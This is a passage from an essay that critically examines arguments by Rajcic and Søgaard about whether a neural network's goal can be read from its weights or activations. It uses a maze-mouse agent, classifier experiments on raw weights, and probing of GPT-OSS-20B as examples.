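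A score of zero in the empty maze means that this maze cannot reveal the mouse's goal. Putting the cheese back would fix this, as would using a maze where the mouse's moves affect the score. Even the empty maze can be informative if the mouse doesn't know that it is empty. A mouse looking for cheese would have reason to check each dead end once, whereas one moving at random would keep returning to the same ones. The objection is a good reason to report the conditions with every score, but it doesn't show that no score is objective.

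In the third argument, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that an agent's internal states need not contain its whole goal, because the environment helps to define it. A mouse that has learned to search for cheese, for example, might be aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows that they are the same planet.

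As long as cheese is the only yellow thing around, "cheese" and "something yellow" both correctly describe what the mouse seeks. When the experimenter adds a yellow gem, what the mouse does depends on what it detects, not on what its search usually led to. In the line-and-gem experiments, even the random seed could change what the agents responded to. "Something yellow" is therefore the better description for predicting behaviour under new conditions. The argument still shows that the goal cannot be read from activations alone, because finding a detector for yellow would not reveal that the yellow things in training had been cheese.

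The last argument is an experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard, who trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a linear and a non-linear classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither did better than chance. They infer that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the weights contain no recognisable sign of it, although they acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure.

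That explanation is quite plausible. The information is in the weights, since running a network on a few examples shows which task it performs. But raw weights are a difficult input. In a network with hidden units, swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten units can be ordered in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, and 1,000 examples would cover very few of them. Even failure in a fair test would be weak evidence about goals in an agent, because sorting points into two classes does not involve steering towards an outcome.

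Researchers have had more success with activations. They used them to decode the goal's approximate position in GPT-OSS-20B and the cheese's position in the maze network. In both cases they studied a single network and knew which object to look for. If networks can implement the same target in many ways, a probe trained on one network may not work on another, and researchers may have to repeat the search for each new network.
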